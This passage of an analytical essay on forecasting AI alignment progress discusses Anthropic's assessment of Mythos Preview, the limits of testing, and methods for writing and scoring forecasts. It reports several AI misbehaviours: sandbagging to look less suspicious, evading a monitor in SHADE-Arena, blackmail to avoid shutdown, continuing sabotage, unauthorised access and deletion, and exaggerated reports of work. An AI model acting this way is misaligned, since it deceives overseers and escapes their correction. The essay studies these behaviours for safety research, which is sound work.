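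Anthropic also required an early version of Mythos Preview to pass a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before deploying the model widely inside the company in February. The model passed, but Anthropic later said it had not been aware of the level of risk when it decided to deploy it, and the most worrying behaviour it saw came from complex internal use rather than its test suite. Anthropic withheld the model from general release mainly because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

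### Could a misaligned model pass the tests?

Anthropic concluded in April, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the main argument for this conclusion, that the assessment would probably have detected a model with consistent misaligned goals. It also argues that models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, so the assessment matters less than it may seem.

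The commenter mkatavic makes the objection more general in *mkatavic's Shortform*. A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests could mean that the model is better aligned or that it is better at hiding misalignment, and more capable models should be better at both. Suppose a forecaster gives better alignment a 70% chance before seeing the results. If a better-aligned model would show the lower rate 90% of the time and a model that is better at hiding misalignment would show it 80% of the time, seeing the lower rate raises the forecaster's estimate to only about 72%.

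Evidence about the model's ability to hide is more useful. Suppose the model also does badly on a test of that ability, which would happen 90% of the time under the first explanation but only 30% of the time under the second. The forecaster's confidence that the model is better aligned then rises from 72% to 89%.

Anthropic ran tests of this kind. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. It also failed to keep a password secret over long conversations with an AI investigator. These results support Anthropic's position, although the rise in SHADE-Arena success is a worrying trend.

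A model might fail such tests on purpose. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two of them, which surprised Anthropic. The company considers deliberate failure unlikely, because Mythos Preview would have had to choose a believable level of performance without revealing this in its reasoning. But Anthropic found one transcript from a different test in which Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious.

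Anthropic also tested its audit on a model it had trained to be harmful. The model inserted bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed it. In an earlier exercise, auditors had caught all three sabotaging models, but those models acted more openly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), thinks the failure confirms that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every test. He still accepted Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview, but he disagrees more strongly about future models, for which he would find a clean record less reassuring.

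Anthropic's August report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that each is unlikely or that the company would probably limit the damage. Mowshowitz replies in his review that success against eight dangers a company has prepared for is a poor guide to dangers it has not thought of. Held-out tests are used for the same reason. Anthropic answers that other dangers would involve similar steps, so the same defences should work against most of them. That is plausible for known kinds of failure, but no one can check in advance whether it holds for unknown ones.

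### Judges from the same family

Developers often use their own models to evaluate their new ones. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each of its training environments might encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored more than 5, as well as the 0.3% that the model had failed to rate, and found nothing of concern. But if the model was poor at recognizing what encourages power-seeking, it could have scored a dangerous environment below 5, and staff would not have reviewed it.

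As with ensembles of reward models, adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic tests whether its judges favour Claude models, but this test can't detect a mistake that all Claude models make.

The best check on a laboratory's claim is evidence from outside the company. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with such research much less often than earlier models. This is encouraging, but all the models UK AISI tested could distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. Outside testers also found some of the worst results. When an external partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a record of AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun, the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. Andon Labs, which runs business simulations,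 found that an early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than two earlier Claude models when instructed to maximise profits. Anthropic published both findings alongside its claim that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model.

### Training away the warning signs

Developers try to correct any misbehaviour that their tests reveal, but they may remove the symptom and leave the cause. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then spent several months on a fix. A year after the original findings, Anthropic reported four more kinds of failure in simulations, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. *The perilous state of frontier AI* argues that the blackmail fix prevented none of them.

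This shows that the fix was narrow, but it doesn't show that the models only learned to hide blackmail, since fraud and blackmail may have different causes. Anthropic also says it used training data very unlike the blackmail test so that the models wouldn't just learn to pass that test. A forecaster should therefore credit the fix with reducing blackmail but expect little improvement in other behavior, unless new tests show a wider effect.

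Anthropic handled the reckless behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions in a similar way. It added training environments that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access or deleting things to get around a problem. Some began after the model had misbehaved, so that it would learn to admit what it had done. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, since that could have taught the model to break the rules more discreetly. They also did not copy the internal settings in which the worst incidents had occurred.

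All the severe incidents Anthropic saw before the April release involved model versions that predated its most effective training changes. This is some of the best evidence of real improvement, because it covers ordinary internal work as well as tests. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how much each version was used, since the later versions may have had less time to fail. The July incidents show that the improvement did not extend reliably to Mythos 5 in less restricted settings.

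Experiments also provide evidence that fixes can generalise. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving general ability. Public benchmarks could already measure these failures, so the result is more relevant to known problems than to hidden ones.

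Everyday use provides another check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that do sloppy work and exaggerate their achievements. The author mostly has Anthropic's models in mind, and says they use them on unusually difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, which makes these problems more common and more visible. Such reports can't establish an average failure rate. They are most useful for choosing new tests, which a developer should then run on its older models as well. mkatavic proposes this for every new generation, because a newly written test can show whether a model has improved on problems its developer wasn't already trying to fix.

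## Making and scoring the forecast

The best-known public commitment on alignment progress was a goal with no stated probability of success. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. According to a footnote, success included convincing machine learning and safety researchers that OpenAI had solved the problem.

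Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, gave a timetable in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. It wanted to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026 and to have solved the whole problem by mid-2027. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

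OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Half a dozen sources said the team never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the computing power coming at the end. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken the promise.

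The deadline is some months away, so the goal has not formally failed, but the team that promised to report on it no longer exists. The milestones are also hard to judge. AI agents have since found ways to reduce ten known kinds of alignment failure, but Leike gave no test for whether this counts as mostly done.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives actual probabilities. In early 2024, Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

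- 5–10% for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text
- 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally favours misaligned personas, the characters a model can adopt
- 20–25% for extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, which could reward seeking power

By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text had not become agents with goals of their own. Moving from the middle of the old range to the middle of the new one divides the odds by about 2.6, which implies that Hubinger judged the evidence to be about 2.6 times as likely if pre-training was safe as if it was not. Hubinger gave no new numbers for the other two estimates, and considered the third largely untested because developers had done little training of that kind. None of the estimates has a deadline, so the absence of a catastrophe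 can never prove them too high.

In the April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic forecast that it would probably give a higher risk rating to a much more capable model with similar tendencies. In the same section, Anthropic warned that alignment depends heavily on the details of fine-tuning, so the assessment may not apply to the next model, and that it must speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The section gives no probabilities or dates and does not define "much more capable", but readers could still apply the forecast to Mythos 5 using the published capability scores and risk ratings.

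The forecasts of AI progress that are easiest to check barely cover alignment. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted five benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk levels in four areas, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about AI. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion). The question closest to alignment was about OpenAI's risk level for model autonomy, which measures what a model could do, not how it tends to behave. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the next survey's topics as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion.

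| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four-year goal | None | Mid-2027 | Whether researchers are convinced |
| Hubinger's three estimates | Yes | None | A catastrophe with a known cause |
| Anthropic on future models | "Likely" | None | The risk rating of a much more capable model |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Yes, for risk levels | End of 2025 | Published figures, but none on alignment |

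Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 that come closest to what a forecaster of alignment needs. They named each misbehaviour, predicted its rate and set the period in which they would measure it.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Suppose a laboratory announces on 15 January 2027 that it has a better evaluator for spotting replies that help someone commit fraud. Its current chat model gives 10 such replies per 100,000. A forecaster wants to know whether the upgrade will lower that rate within a year, and writes the following question:

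*By 15 January 2028, will the laboratory have released a chat model that it trained with the new evaluator, that did better than its predecessor on a held-out test of helping with fraud, and that gave such replies less often in real use?*

Outsiders can't count replies in private conversations, so the forecaster has to use the laboratory's published figures. The same grader must score both models. The measurement period also matters because rates change from week to week. Williams and colleagues measured from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release.

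The forecaster must also decide what happens if the figures are never published. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI's risk level for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question was never answered. Cancelling such questions tends to leave bad results out of the score, because laboratories have more reason to withhold them. Counting missing figures as a "no" keeps these questions in the score, but then the forecast is partly about whether the laboratory will publish. In this example, the forecaster cancels the question if the figures are not published and records every cancellation.

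### Multiplying the steps

All three parts of the question have to come true, so the probability is

$$P(\text{used in training}) \times P(\text{held-out score improves} \mid \text{used}) \times P(\text{real rate falls} \mid \text{both}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The first two numbers below are assumptions. A laboratory that announces an evaluator probably intends to train with it, but might use it only for monitoring. The 0.6 is a guess that allows for how often better evaluators have failed to produce better policies. The third number comes from the earlier comparison of Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts.

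| Step | Held-out test uses adversarial prompts | Held-out test simulates deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training (assumed) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Held-out score improves (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Direction carries over to real use | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The choice of test seems to matter a great deal, but 0.54 and 0.92 are only rough substitutes for the probability in the formula. Both figures cover only large changes, which a forecaster can't pick out in advance, and they combine predicted rises with predicted falls, while this question depends only on falls.

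Williams and colleagues published results for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which allow a closer match. Of the 16 falls the simulation predicted, 11 happened (69%), as did 7 of the 10 predicted by the challenging prompts (70%). With 0.7 as the third input, the forecast is 0.34 for either test, and the difference between 0.26 and 0.44 disappears.

With so few cases, the 95% interval around 0.7 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for both tests. The cases are also not independent, since for GPT-5.2 the simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories and was wrong about three. All the cases come from one company, and each release included many changes besides an evaluator.

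The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The ranges for the first two inputs are again assumptions.

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Held-out score improves | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Direction carries over | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.19 to 0.43 |

The forecast is 0.07 with every input at its low value and 0.68 with every input at its high value. The second input has the largest effect, so more research on it would help most. The forecaster would learn more from a short trial training run than from a better estimate of whether the laboratory will use its own evaluator.

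### Small changes and rare failures

Suppose the simulation predicts that the rate will fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000. That is a factor of 1.43, which is smaller than the simulation's median error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would put the real rate at 10.5 or 4.7, so the prediction is compatible with a slight rise.

It is still some evidence of a fall. If the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, a median error of 1.5 gives these chances that the real rate will be below 10:

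| Predicted rate per 100,000 | Chance that the real rate is below 10 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 57% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 98% |

The last figure implies too much confidence. A bell curve this narrow would make a 21-fold error almost impossible, yet the simulation was off by that much for calculator hacking. But the table still shows why a forecaster should consider the size of the predicted fall as well as its direction.

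The measured outcome is also noisy. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4. In two samples of that size, rates of 10 and 7 per 100,000 would produce about 70 and 49 bad replies. The difference of 21 is just under twice its standard error of 11. With 100,000 replies from each model, the expected counts would be 10 and 7, and chance could easily reverse the order of the observed counts.

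Forecasting only whether the rate will be lower has a weakness, because an unchanged model would show a lower count about half the time. The forecaster could instead require a fall by a factor of at least 1.5, but should then expect far fewer successes. Of the 27 changes that Williams and colleagues published for disallowed content, 13 were falls, and only 5 of those were by a factor of 1.5 or more.

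Failures are usually too rare to appear in a held-out test. Suppose the new model passes 1,000 independent trials without helping with fraud once. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (300 per 100,000) at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the old model's rate in real use. If the trials used ordinary prompts, a perfect score would not show that the new model is any better. To rule out a rate of 10 per 100,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure among the 1,000 would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

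The trials also have to be independent. If the laboratory ran 20 prompts 50 times each, and the model always responded to a given prompt the same way, only 20 of the trials would be independent, and the limit would be about 14%.

The 0.3% is an upper limit and is usually far too high as a best estimate, but zero is too low. Williams and colleagues added half a failure to the count and one trial to the total, which gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%. The adjustment matters most when there are few failures.

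An auditor looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour needs even more data, because they may overlook a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times, and allowed for up to 10 new kinds. With 700,000 replies, they could then rule out new kinds more common than 2.86 per 100,000, a rate at which a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average. If they could reliably notice a single example, the limit for one kind of misbehaviour would be about 0.43 per 100,000.

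### Updating the forecast

New evidence should change the forecast by changing a particular input. If the laboratory confirms that it trained its next model with the new evaluator, the first input becomes 1 and the forecast rises from 0.34 to 0.42. If the model then does better on the held-out test, the forecast rises to 0.7. If the laboratory decides to use the evaluator only for monitoring, the answer is "no", although monitoring might still prevent some harm.

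Most evidence is less decisive. Suppose a short training run with the new evaluator lowers the rate of bad replies on the held-out test. The forecaster thinks this would happen 80% of the time if the full run is going to succeed on that test and 30% of the time if it is not. The second input then becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = 0.8,$$

which raises the forecast to 0.45.

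A few more points of evaluator accuracy should barely change the forecast, given the plateau in training results. A rising training reward should not change it much either, since the reward also rises when a policy exploits its evaluator. If the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, the forecaster should lower the third input. If the laboratory replaces its grader, the forecaster should first ask whether it will score the old model again, because otherwise nobody can settle the question.

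### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Forecasters often estimate each step separately, which causes an error when something affects several steps at once.

The laboratory's general competence is one such factor. Suppose a forecaster thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be careful or careless:

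| | Used in training | Held-out score improves | Real rate falls | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful laboratory | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Careless laboratory | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.34, but the true probability is 0.41. Success at one step is evidence that the laboratory is careful, which makes success at the later steps more likely. Once the forecaster takes this into account, the second and third inputs become 0.64 and 0.80, and the product equals the true probability.

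Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the held-out test has a 50% chance of sharing the training evaluator's weakness. If it does, the score improves 90% of the time, partly because the policy has learned to exploit the weakness, and the real rate then falls only 50% of the time. If it doesn't, the score improves 30% of the time, and the real rate then falls 90% of the time. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.7, but the true probability of all three steps is 0.29, because many of the improved scores come from the flawed test.

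A forecaster who suspects either problem should work out the forecast separately for each case and then average the results, as in the table.

### The case against breaking the forecast into steps

A long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a combined probability of 0.35, and adding five more such steps lowers it to 0.21. The probability of each step should rise as the steps become smaller, but the difference between 0.9 and 0.96 is hard to judge.

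The multiplication also leaves out every other way in which the rate could fall. The laboratory might improve its training data, change the model's standing instructions or attract users who ask about fraud less often. The question above excludes these cases on purpose, because it asks whether the upgrade went through every step. Someone who only wants to know whether the rate will fall has to add them back:

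| What happens | Probability | Chance that the real rate falls | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training, held-out score improves | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Used in training, no improvement | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Not used in training | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.49 |

The 0.18 comes from the 11 cases in which the simulation predicted a rise, since the real rate fell in two of them. The 0.48 is the share of all 27 changes that were falls. (The contributions add up to 0.49 before rounding.)

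This longer calculation gives almost the same answer as the 0.48 that a forecaster could have taken directly from past deployment rates. The match is partly a coincidence, but it is a good reason to start with the direct method if the only question is whether the rate will fall.

Direct extrapolation can also mislead. OpenAI's real rate for non-violent wrongdoing, a category close to help with fraud, fell at each of the three releases, from 31.0 per 100,000 to 23.6, 13.2 and 11.4. A common rule for short records adds one success and one failure, which puts the chance of another fall at 4 out of 5. But across the nine categories, trends rarely lasted. After a fall, the rate fell again at the next release in only 4 of 10 cases. The rate for hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0, fell to 17.8, then rose to 39.0. A forecast somewhat above 0.48 is reasonable for non-violent wrongdoing, but 0.8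 relies too much on three changes in a category whose steady decline is partly luck.

The forecaster also can't tell from past rates whether an upgrade caused them to fall. To find out, the laboratory would have to train two versions of the model, one with the old evaluator and one with the new, and compare them on the same simulated conversations. Extrapolation is weakest when something new happens, such as the release of an agent that works for days without supervision. The steps are more useful then, because the forecaster can change the one that the new situation affects.

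A sensible approach is to make both forecasts before looking at either result. If the forecasts differ widely, the forecaster has probably forgotten a route to success or given one of the steps too extreme a probability.

### Scoring the result

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

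| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

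In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity would rise, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rose, so the scores were 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, with an average of 0.26. That is slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

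A single alignment forecast is even less informative about a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true probability is 0.44, and two forecasters say 0.44 and 0.26. The first will score better by only 0.032 on average, while the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18. The first forecaster's lead would take about 120 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. Questions about 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one new model aren't independent, because one change in training can affect many of them. A forecaster should therefore make many small forecasts across several laboratories and releases.

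The Brier score works less well for forecasts of a rare event's rate. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 1 and 19 get the same penalty for being off by 9, although the first is too low by a factor of 10 and the second is too high by a factor of less than 2. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score, based on the probability each forecast gave to the observed counts. In this example, it penalises the forecast of 1 more than five times as heavily as the forecast of 19.

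One wrong number can also change which forecast scores better. In the registered forecasts, the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of stating invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same, look worse than it was. The simulation had the better average score before the team corrected the error and the worse one after. The team could find and report the mistake because it had written down its forecasts, data and scoring rule before looking at the outcomes.
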